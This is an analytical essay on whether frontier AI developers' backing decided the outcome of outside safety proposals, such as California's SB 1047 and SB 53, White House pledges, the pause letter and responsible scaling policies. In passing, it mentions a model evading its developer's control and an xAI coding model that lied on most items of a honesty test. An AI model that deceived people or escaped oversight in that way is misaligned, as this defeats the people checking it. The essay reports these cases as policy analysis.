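# Whether frontier developers' endorsement decided the fate of outside AI safety proposals

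## What counts as an outside proposal, an endorsement and adoption

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies took on a set of voluntary safety commitments, which the White House announced the same day in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The following year, Anthropic (2024) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic was one of the developers the bill would have covered, and it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom (2024) vetoed it.

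Frontier developers build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 governments, legislators, nonprofits and researchers have asked these companies to test their models before release, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. The harms they want to prevent are mostly rare and very large. SB 53, a 2025 California law, counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through, for example, expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Some of these requests became pledges or laws and others came to nothing. The companies backed some and fought others. Whether comparing their positions with the outcomes shows that the companies decide depends a good deal on what counts as an outside proposal, as backing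 and as success.

### Developers and outsiders

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies need an exact threshold to know whether a statute covers them, but the looser definition works better for comparing cases across several years because the amount of computing that marks the frontier changes. California's legislators told a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

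An outside proposal is a safety measure put forward by a government, legislator, nonprofit or researcher rather than by a frontier developer for itself. Few proposals stay purely outside. The Associated Press (2023), in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules*, described the 2023 commitments as "brokered" by the Biden administration, which had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI two months earlier. SB 1047 came from a state senator, but Anthropic sent in amendments and judged the later text to be about halfway between the original bill and its own suggested version. Even SB 53, which three advocacy groups sponsored, had as its central duty the publication of a safety framework, which the major developers had already taken up voluntarily, as legislators acknowledged in the law's findings.

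It helps to distinguish texts that outsiders wrote alone from those they negotiated or co-wrote with companies. A bill can change from one kind to the other between introduction and final vote, so the classification depends on the date. A developer that praises a text it helped write is partly praising its own work, so its praise is weak evidence that outsiders can influence the developer.

### Grading the support and the result

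Endorsement is a developer's public statement or signature in favour of a proposal. It comes in degrees, and a plain count of supporters and opponents hides most of them. A five-step scale runs as follows, from warmest to coldest:

- Active support: the company works to get the proposal through, by lobbying, testifying or campaigning. An old case from another field is workers' compensation in the United States. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe how the National Civic Federation, in which prominent businessmen played a guiding role, campaigned for compensation laws in the early twentieth century.
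- Public approval: the company declares itself in favour, or signs, and there is no sign that it did much more.
- Conditional or lukewarm approval: the company wants changes first, or approves with reservations. Anthropic did each in turn on SB 1047. It offered support if legislators amended the bill, and when they had adopted many of its amendments it gave the governor a favourable assessment but added that it was "not certain of this".
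- Silence while a trade group opposes: the company takes no position, and an association that lobbies for many companies fights the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto of SB 1047 in its own name, and a member company that kept quiet would belong here.
- Open opposition: the company argues against the proposal in its own name. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, counted OpenAI among the companies resisting SB 1047.

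Political scientists who study the welfare state have used a coarser version of this scale. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, sorted employers into three groups and found that they had often been antagonists, sometimes consenters and very rarely protagonists. The AI scale splits the middle group, mainly because of trade associations, whose opposition may not reflect their members' views. Chapin (2019), commenting on work by the political scientist Peter Swenson about American health care reform, noted his finding that associations often opposed reform without strong support from members. Outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether it is letting its association oppose a proposal on its behalf or disagrees with the association.

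Adoption is formal acceptance by someone with the authority to give it, as when a company signs a proposal or a legislature and governor enact it. It is the first of three steps. A proposal is then implemented when developers do what it asks, and kept when they continue even though doing so puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when a promised safeguard would delay a release while a competitor ships. A proposal can be adopted with everyone's approval and still be abandoned at the third step.

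SB 53 can be placed on both scales, endorsement and adoption. In its analysis *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic among the supporters, which establishes at least public approval. Two business groups opposed the bill, and three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended, so endorsement has to be scored separately for each developer. California accepted the bill on 29 September 2025. Implementation is a separate step, and the statute treats it as one by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Keeping is harder still to secure by law. A large developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, and the committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers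 disclose. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still loosen a limit that had become burdensome.

### Consent to a pledge and support for a law

Some proposals are for pledges that only a developer can make. For example, only OpenAI can promise that OpenAI will submit its models to outside testing before release. Signing such a pledge both endorses and adopts it. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 21 July 2023 as the date the White House commitments were both proposed and enacted. Citing these pledges as evidence that endorsement predicts adoption would count one event twice. The open questions about a pledge are who declined to sign, how much the companies shaped the wording, and what they did afterwards.

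Laws work differently, because a state can impose one on a company that opposes it. AGORA's dates for SB 53 are 7 January and 29 September 2025. Over those months, legislators, committees and the governor made the decisions, and a developer's support was one of several things they considered.

Hacker and Pierson separate two sources of business power over legislation. Instrumental power consists of lobbying, campaign money and friends in office. Structural power comes from companies' ability to choose where to invest. Officials who fear job losses hold back even if no company has asked them to. Hacker and Pierson expect structural power to affect American states more than the federal government, since a firm can leave a state more easily than a country. Its strength also depends on whether officials believe that the firm would leave. In the fight over SB 1047, ThePrint reported, Meta warned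 that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. An appeal to structural power is also lobbying when it is made in a letter to the bill's author, so the two are not always easy to separate.

A company can also have a motive for supporting a law that it lacks for signing a pledge, because a law binds its rivals too. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raises the possibility that AI companies will lobby for safety standards that work as barriers to entry, because a big company can bear the large fixed costs of compliance more easily than a newcomer. The paper also reports a more charitable motive from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who worried that other companies might not match OpenAI's safety standards unless regulation required it. Either motive would produce the same public statement. There is less reason to suspect the first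 motive with SB 53, because its heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Predicting and deciding

Suppose a man comes home every evening, smells what is on the stove and announces that it is exactly what he felt like eating. You could predict dinner almost perfectly from his announcements, but they have no effect on it because the person cooking has already chosen the meal. If he said one night that he wanted something else, the family would still eat what was on the stove.

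A developer's endorsement predicts adoption if knowing about it helps one guess whether a proposal will be adopted. It decides adoption if the outcome would have been different had the developer taken the other side and everything else stayed the same. Pledges meet the second condition trivially, since a developer adopts a pledge by endorsing it, but for a law it has to be shown without observing what would have happened had the developer taken the other side.

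Hacker and Pierson argue that a match between what business wanted and what government did does not establish influence, and they built their method around this problem. The match may be a coincidence. Or the policy may have come first and the approval later, as companies that had no hope of repeal accepted the law, got its details softened or changed their minds. A developer's praise for a two-year-old rule is therefore weak evidence of why the rule passed. The relevant position is the one the developer held while the outcome was still undecided, though even this may reflect a calculation about what is achievable, which Hacker and Pierson call an "induced" or "strategic" preference.

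### Three explanations to test

Suppose that the proposals which developers endorse do turn out to be the ones that pass. At least three accounts would fit.

The most direct explanation is that backing causes adoption. Officials want assurance that a rule is workable and will not drive an industry away, and a developer's support gives them that. If this is right, support given early, while a bill is in doubt, should improve its chances, and determined opposition should usually defeat it. American states before the New Deal behaved much like this. Hacker and Pierson found that social reforms without the acquiescence or support of employers "were invariably either blocked or radically watered-down", especially in industrial states. They also show that this changed when the Great Depression moved social policy to the federal level, where employers could no longer play one state against another,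 and Congress passed the Social Security Act in a political climate much more hostile to business. Companies' power to block a proposal may therefore depend on the political setting.

On another account companies back what they expect to pass. The best-documented case is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, which Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, reconstructed from archives. Business groups and the American Medical Association fought the idea for years. Then the Democratic landslide of 1964 made some version of it nearly certain, and the opponents began to offer plans of their own. The doctors drafted a scheme for the poor. A Republican congressman proposed voluntary insurance, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote in February 1965 that industry could strongly support it. Someone tallying public positions would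 have found business endorsement just before enactment and might well have inferred that business brought Medicare about. Broockman concludes that none of these actors wanted the programme. They wanted something smaller than what was coming. (The tactic went badly wrong. The chairman of the House committee combined the rival plans with the administration's bill, and the law came out larger than anyone had expected. Insincere support can still change a text.)

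Some historians of business read such episodes differently. Swenson points to companies' private statements of support for welfare programmes, where they had less reason to pose, and Chapin credits him with finding significant business backing for federal programmes in the health care debates after 1960. Outside health care, Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objected to scholars' assumption that polluting firms preferred cap and trade, a system of tradable emission permits, to having no climate law. Companies can also understate their support. Broockman's list of reasons for misstatement includes withholding support from a bill one would accept, in the hope of further concessions, so open opposition is no more reliable than praise as a guide to what a company wants. He proposes tracking what an actor said at different times and to different audiences. AI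 companies' private statements are mostly missing from the record, so the remaining evidence is timing, especially whether a developer became more supportive of a bill when its text changed or when its chances of passing did.

The remaining explanation is that legislators cut a bill until companies accept it and it can pass, so the cuts lead to both support and passage. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists many changes made "to address opposition concerns", including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowering the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not record who asked for each change, and the opponents it named were associations, so the list does not prove that any particular developer got the changes it wanted.

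If companies get provisions cut from bills, their influence shows in the wording, and a count of bills passed will miss it. Hacker and Pierson make the general point with two actors who want policies at opposite ends of a range. When the only options left are both near one actor's end, the other can win the final vote and still have lost the larger contest, because somebody had already settled which options were available. In the United States, for example, six states had old-age pension laws by 1929, but the whole country had only about 1,000 recipients, so a count of laws would overstate the reformers' success.

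The three accounts can all be true, whether of different bills or of the same one. A developer can ask for cuts, endorse the trimmed bill because it now seems likely to pass, and thereby reassure an undecided governor. But a developer's acceptance does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. Anthropic became more favorable to SB 1047 after legislators adopted many of its amendments, which fits the cutting account, but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

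## The 2023 White House commitments and other pledges that take effect by signature

A company adopts a voluntary pledge by signing it, so the 2023 White House commitments can't show whether endorsement leads to adoption. They can still show what wording the sixteen companies that eventually signed accepted, and what those companies did afterwards.

### Who shaped the text

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

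Some of what the companies pledged in the White House commitments came from the government. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk six months before the pledge. The commitments cite that framework as an example of the standards companies should develop and adopt together.

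Other clauses look as though the companies had a say in them. The testing and reporting duties cover only future models, so they required no changes to products already on sale. The security commitment asks companies to guard unreleased models as core intellectual property, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The eighth commitment, to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for society's benefit, largely describes the business they were already in. The second commitment asks companies to establish or join a forum for safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month. The White House may have pushed them to do this, or it may have written down what they were already planning.

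These are guesses from the wording, since the published text has no drafting history. But needing each company's signature gave the companies leverage. The White House could not outvote a reluctant company, so each one could refuse to sign until the wording was acceptable to it, and the White House's only alternative would have been to go ahead without that company.

### Three rounds of signatures and a change of scope

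Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. On 12 September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after it launched its own AI product. xAI is the most obvious absence, though it signed the similar Seoul commitments in May 2024.

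The companies in the second round accepted essentially the same eight commitments as the first seven companies, so they probably had little influence over the terms. The White House did change which models the pledge covered. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others listed as examples of that frontier. In September, they applied only to models more powerful than the most advanced model of the company making the commitment.

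The difference matters most for companies behind the leaders. Under the July wording, a company whose best model was much weaker than GPT-4 could have released several better models in a row, and none would have been covered until one was more powerful than any other in the industry. The September wording covers the company's next model that improves on its own best. Both versions let a company release a new model weaker than its best without testing it or reporting on it, and neither explains how to measure which of two models is more powerful overall.

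### Scoring the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check what the companies did. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. They used only what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

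The security commitment, for example, concerns model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The commitment includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and working with the weights in a secure environment. Each of these measures became an indicator. A company received credit only if it showed that it protected weights in particular, not for general good practice in cloud security.

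Anthropic got the point for a secure environment because it had described measures specifically for protecting weights, such as two-party controls. It got the insider-threat point because a published policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. It missed the access point because that policy discussed tools for managing access without tying them to weights. Two points out of three gave Anthropic 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon and Google earned one point each. Meta scored zero because it had only announced an intention. IBM and Nvidia also scored zero because, although they sold related security services to customers, they had not clearly said that they used them on their own models.

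The average on this commitment was 17%, with eleven companies, including Palantir, at zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23%. The table uses 23%, as their detailed results do.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
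| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The companies' mean score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30.

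Default points inflate the overall mean somewhat. Half of the companies received all four watermarking points because they had no flagship model that produced audio or images. Palantir earned 14 points, seven of them by default. Without the questions that did not apply, the sixteen companies would have earned just under half of the available points.

Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. The companies promised to protect children, for example, but the text doesn't say how to judge whether they have. The researchers gave Meta that point for its partnerships against child abuse material, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. They credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

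### What a low score means

A company can score zero without having broken its word, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apple got no point for internal testing because it described manual and automatic red-teaming but did not say which risks it covered. Companies also have good reason not to disclose some security measures, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights might help a thief. Points are usually based on the company's own description of what it does.

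Public reporting is the exception, because the companies had promised to publish. If a report on a covered model is missing, the company broke its promise, whatever it did in private. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only five got the point for safety evaluations, and five for the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to get both. This is the study's best evidence that companies kept the convenient parts of the pledge and neglected others, but it isn't conclusive. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but got no point because the evaluations didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The study also scored each company on its flagship model, and some of those models may have been too weak for the pledge to cover.

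### Early signatories and the missing comparison

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. This gap may reflect resources rather than keenness to sign, since the July group consisted mostly of large companies and leading developers, with staff and money for testing and for writing it up. Inflection, a smaller company that also signed in July, scored 37%, level with the lowest scores in the September group. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and all of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024.

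Size doesn't fully explain the scores either. Apple and Nvidia are enormous but scored 13% and 50%. (Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.) Forum membership itself earned points on two indicators, but these could account for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems plausible, and it is also what one would expect if those companies had helped to write the text.

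The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. The study has no scores for companies that didn't sign and none for the signatories before they signed. When the researchers used an AI search tool to find further evidence, they asked it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Some points rest on even older documents, so the pledge can't have caused what they describe. Meta's 67% for addressing society's greatest challenges comes from two of its own documents from 2022, one about a climate partnership with a university and the other about a training course. Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a 2019 document.

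Some of the companies' later actions do look like implementation. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and no other signatory earned the point for sharing information with government. The two companies might have agreed to this without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly so that outsiders can see whether the promise changed anything. Scores for comparable companies that did not sign, such as xAI, would also help show this.

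The study does establish that signing is a poor guide to how much a company will do, or at least how much it will disclose. All sixteen companies accepted essentially the same commitments, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration used the same mechanism on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed, and co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, as had Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, which did not sign the accord.

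The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's main terms. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

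The outside check is an advance on 2023, when the White House set up no way of monitoring the companies. But "as intended" leaves a lot to the company, since an auditor could find that weak controls work exactly as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says may raise antitrust concerns. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. That is a fair question, though her firm sells AI assessments and she has a commercial interest in the answer. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a future study like that of Wang and colleagues might have little more information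 to work with than theirs did.

Like the 2023 commitments, the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The two texts differ on what should come next. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wanted new laws. Outside researchers such as Paul Scharre agreed; he thought the pledge valuable but wanted it to lead to regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies intended to keep their 2023 promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text doesn't specify whether a state law such as SB 53 would count. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology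 develops. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

By early December there were deadlines but little sign of implementation. Officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported a White House announcement that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put the internal controls in place, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

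These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, at least in part. Outsiders could check whether a company has an auditor by the end of the year, but they would still need to find out how independent the auditor is, what it examined, and why the company hired it. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering a bill with many of the same principles. A signatory may therefore hire an auditor to keep its pledge or to prepare for legal requirements.

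## Responsible scaling policies and the call for a six-month pause

Two 2023 proposals went further than the White House commitments and asked developers to stop building more capable models, at least for a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for an immediate halt, which no leading developer carried out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, wanted each developer to write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. Twelve companies had published such documents by December 2025.

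METR's proposal, which developers endorsed, is the one that spread. But it was also much easier for them to accept than a six-month pause, and METR had consulted at least one developer while working it out.

### Two appeals to stop

In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

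Sam Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, though he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI's plans therefore matched part of the request, but Altman did not present them as compliance, and OpenAI remained free to change them.

In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely and strong public support for building them. Bengio signed again, but Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk did not. A missing signature is weaker evidence than a public refusal, since people ignore open letters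 for many reasons. Still, Musk had signed the pause letter before he ran a frontier developer.

### How far the RSP was an outside idea

METR presented its proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023. Anthropic's first policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September. The two organisations had clearly been talking. METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and in a footnote it cited a blog post from Anthropic, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. It did not explain who had contributed what.

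METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organisation, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with framing. At the time, Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and was married to Anthropic's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls working with METR to "develop and pitch" the idea to companies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

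The general scheme seems to have come largely from outsiders, while each company wrote its own rules. Karnofsky says he expected companies to push back on anything they could not achieve, because they knew better than he did what was feasible. METR designed RSPs so that safety-minded developers could adopt them on their own, and said they were no substitute for regulation. This makes the RSP closer to a negotiated text than to one that outsiders wrote alone.

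### Five components and a worked example

METR asked each developer to decide five things. It used the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon to show how they fit together.

- Limits: the developer decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with its current safeguards. Here the limit is the ability to walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work.
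- Protections: it decides what it would need in order to handle such a model safely. It must be able to stop users from getting this help, and its security must be good enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights.
- Evaluation: it tests its models on a schedule that should catch early signs of the ability.
- Response: it decides what to do if the ability arrives before the protections. A developer that can't prevent misuse withholds the model from everyone, including its own staff. One that can't prevent theft secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with this ability until its security improves.
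- Accountability: it arranges for others to check that it is keeping the policy, lets outsiders criticise it, and avoids changing it in a rushed or opaque way.

Anthropic built its policy on this pattern. It set one limit at a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reaching that limit would trigger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, as well as stronger protection for the model's weights.

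In practice, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the limit. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that a model had crossed the limit.

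Karnofsky's account of Anthropic is the best evidence that a responsible scaling policy can change what a company does. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like its policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He has a stake in the matter, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but his account is specific about how the policy worked. He says staff knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and anyone whose decision endangered it met resistance.

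In its first annual review, described on its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also show how easily a company can adjust a standard it is having trouble meeting.

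### Why companies could accept it

A company gives up little on the day it adopts an RSP. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented this as an advantage. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had been involved in drafting its policy, argued that the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future value than value they already have. He also thought that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer. That is a little unfair to the 2023 letter, which specified a length and a threshold, though it did not define the conditions for resuming training.

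METR hoped that RSPs would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If dangerous abilities never appeared, nobody would have to stop development, so the second group could accept the policy without expecting to give anything up.

RSP proponents did not claim that the policies were as good as a pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a long, global and properly enforced pause, including limits on making some computing hardware, could reduce the risk significantly further. He thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he was unsure whether a pause in the West alone would help. METR edited its post in October 2023 after readers worried that people would take it as presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

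Some readers of Hubinger's post objected that supporters of responsible scaling policies were making stronger measures less likely by calling them unrealistic. One warned that safety advocates might settle for a policy they believed promised a later pause, and that companies would interpret it differently once pausing became costly.

Comparing the letter with RSPs can't isolate the effect of endorsement. The letter asked all developers to take on a heavy burden immediately and together, while RSPs deferred the burden and let each developer write its own policy. That difference probably explains much of why developers rejected the pause and accepted RSPs.

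### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's framework and days before a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments.

At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments turned a practice of a few leading developers into something governments asked of the whole industry.

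METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's index of the policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

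Signing in Seoul was a fair predictor of publishing, but eight of the twenty signatories had not produced the kind of document they promised. It is also unclear how many of the other twelve published because of Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies when they signed, though Google DeepMind had only just published its policy.

METR also recorded which elements each policy contained. Most of the elements on its 2025 list clearly fit under one of the five components from 2023.

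| Component in 2023 | Element METR looked for in 2025 | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Evaluation | Set times or frequency for tests | 9 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
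| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Every company described safeguards for the models it releases, and most need those safeguards anyway for commercial and legal reasons. Every company also kept the right to revise its policy. But Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, which is the part of METR's scheme that most resembles a pause.

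The counts make the policies look somewhat stronger than they are, because METR recorded whether an element was present and not how binding it was. For instance, METR counted xAI as having thresholds, though xAI introduced them as thresholds it "may utilize". Meta, by contrast, states in its policy that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated.

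xAI's record also shows how little an explicit threshold may restrain a company. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), describes what happened after xAI published its full policy in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The policy ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

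OpenAI had a similar dispute over its own wording in February 2026, after it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading, that classification required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity, but neither they nor anyone else outside the company had the power to delay the release.

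### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

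New biological or chemical weapons illustrate the difference. If a model could significantly help a team of experts cause far more damage with them than COVID-19 did, Anthropic recommends that its developer, whoever that is, make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal it. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations for governments. It does not promise to reach the fourth level, or to stop if it can't.

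Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it can do the same. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, although that is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

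The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

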